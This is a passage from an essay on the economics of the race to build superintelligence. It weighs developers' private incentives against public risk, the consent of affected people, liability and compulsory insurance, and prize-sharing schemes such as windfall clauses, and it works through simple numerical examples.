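All these models start from competition. Some critics think the race matters less than the benefits, because people would pursue long life and great wealth even without rivals. On this view, developers go ahead because they consider the risk acceptable, not because competition forces them to, and those who disagree with them have different estimates or values.

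The critics add that developers already have good reason to be careful, since they would die in the catastrophe too. This argument is stronger than it looks, because a selfish person who gets the same benefits and faces the same dangers as everyone else will choose what is best for everyone else. A developer's selfish choice will differ from the best one for others only when the developer receives a benefit that they don't.

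Suppose everybody gains 10 if superintelligence goes well and loses 50 if it goes badly. The average person should then accept any risk below about 17%. A chief executive who also gets a private fortune worth 5 if it goes well should accept up to 23%, so the two disagree only if the risk is between those figures. If the fortune is worth 50, the executive's limit rises to about 55%.

Defenders of the trap explanation reply that the private gains from being ahead can be very large. A company whose models are a few months behind may sell them at a loss while its rivals earn big profits, so a small lead can decide whether it survives. They think many executives would like a year or two for safety testing near the end but can't take it because of competition. They don't claim that companies secretly want a permanent ban.

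As a test, one critic asked whether AI companies were lobbying for slower progress everywhere while moving as fast as they could themselves. The critic knew of no such lobbying. By September 2026 the evidence had changed. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for slower progress. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

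Companies' public support for rules is weaker evidence than their lobbying, and leading companies may want rules that hold back smaller rivals. But Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies can have a selfish reason to want common rules, because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Companies probably build AI because there is demand for it, and competition explains much of their speed.

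### Consent

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy can refuse the operation. If a company builds superintelligence, it affects eight billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it. The lack of consent is an objection even if the odds are good, just as a surgeon who operates on a competent patient against his will wrongs him even if the operation saves his life.

Some people are also willing to take bets that most would refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nate Silver recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would repeatedly press a button with a 50% chance of destroying the world if it otherwise made the world slightly more than twice as good. The expected value rises with each press, but after ten presses the world has less than a 0.1% chance of still existing. Wiblin, the interviewer, had taken this for the sort of thing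 people say in philosophy seminars, but Silver, who spoke to Bankman-Fried several times, thought he was fairly serious.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites two polls of public opinion on AI. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In a YouGov poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. An AI agent gathered these figures for the essay, and neither question asks how much risk people would accept for a cure for cancer. Still, the figures make it hard to claim that the public has silently agreed to the present pace.

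The strongest reply is that delay also affects people who were never asked, including the 60 million who die each year. A woman with incurable cancer and a family too poor to see a doctor have not consented to a moratorium. If everyone had to consent, governments could not allow superintelligence or forbid it.

A defender of the consent objection can answer that a company that builds a dangerous system creates a new threat, whereas a delay only fails to save the woman from the cancer that kills her. This difference is real, but it matters less if a government forcibly stops willing researchers from treating willing patients. Delay also lets the people who survive it make the choice later, while extinction would leave no one to make it.

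Drug regulators face a smaller version of the problem. Approving a drug too early may kill some patients, and approving it too late means others die waiting. Regulators can't ask every future patient, so the public relies on officials who examine the evidence, answer to an elected government and don't profit from sales. A company that decides for itself when superintelligence is safe enough may examine the evidence, but it doesn't answer to an elected government for that decision, and it stands to profit.

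### Liability and insurance

Governments could try to make private bets match public ones by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In the limited-liability example, a 10% chance of paying 450 cancels the company's expected gain of 45, so the company would abandon the project if it had to pay more than 450 of the 1,000 loss. Governments could therefore stop this project without recovering the whole loss, but they would have to recover more than the company owns.

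Compulsory insurance could make the company account for the losses it wouldn't otherwise bear. A policy that covered the other 900 would cost at least 90, turning the company's expected gain of 35 into an expected loss of 55, the same as society's. Insurance would also give the company a reason to take precautions. Suppose it could cut the risk to 2% by spending 20. Without insurance, its expected gain would fall from 35 to 27, so it would have no financial reason to do so. With insurance, the premium would drop to 18, and the safer project would have an expected gain of 9 for both the company and society.

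Insurers would struggle to set that premium because they have no record of past AI catastrophes. An insurer who put the risk at 1% would charge 9 instead of 90, and the dangerous version would go ahead. Insurers also rely on disasters striking a few customers at a time, but one AI failure could hit millions at once. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by making reactor owners buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, then capping what they owe. The public again bears any loss beyond the cap unless Congress finds someone else to pay.

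If everyone dies, there is no court to order compensation and nobody to receive it. Compensating Americans for even an added 1% chance that everyone dies would cost about $34 trillion at Jones's rate, more than any company or insurer could pay.

Tan accepts that nobody can enforce liability after an existential disaster, but thinks it can still deter one. A company doesn't know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, so fear of being sued for a smaller disaster should also make it more careful about an existential one. In his model of two competitors, liability has to be at least twice the loss that a disaster causes to one of them, because both suffer it. The argument works only if the same precautions prevent small and large disasters, and if companies can pay the damages. If courts survived only half of all failures, the penalty in those cases would have to double to have the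 same effect.

### Sharing the prize

Governments can also reduce the advantage of coming first. Suppose two companies are racing, and the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. A company then gains 10 on average by raising its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the companies agree beforehand that the winner will get 60 and the loser 40, the same increase is worth only 2. A company that expected a loss of 5 from the added danger of moving faster would speed up in the first case but not the second.

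Tan calls this prize-sharing and recommends using it alongside liability. One form is a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the idea in a race where each firm cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages competitors to do the same. Companies must make the promise before they know who will win, and someone must be able to enforce it against a winner that may have become extremely powerful.

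Sharing knowledge can also remove the contest. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because none can then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also give dangerous knowledge to people outside the agreement.

Sharing profits with the public does less to prevent a bad project. If the company in the limited-liability example gave away half its profit, its expected value would still be positive, at +12.5, so it would go ahead. Everyone else's expected loss would shrink from 90 to 67.5, but society's total expected value would remain −55.

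Another proposal is to let people around the world buy shares in AI companies. A commenter under *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that this would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in the commenter's view had made catastrophe more likely. A simpler problem is that buyers who pay a fair price are paying the existing owners for the expected gains, while people too poor to buy shares face the same risk of catastrophe without that chance of a profit.
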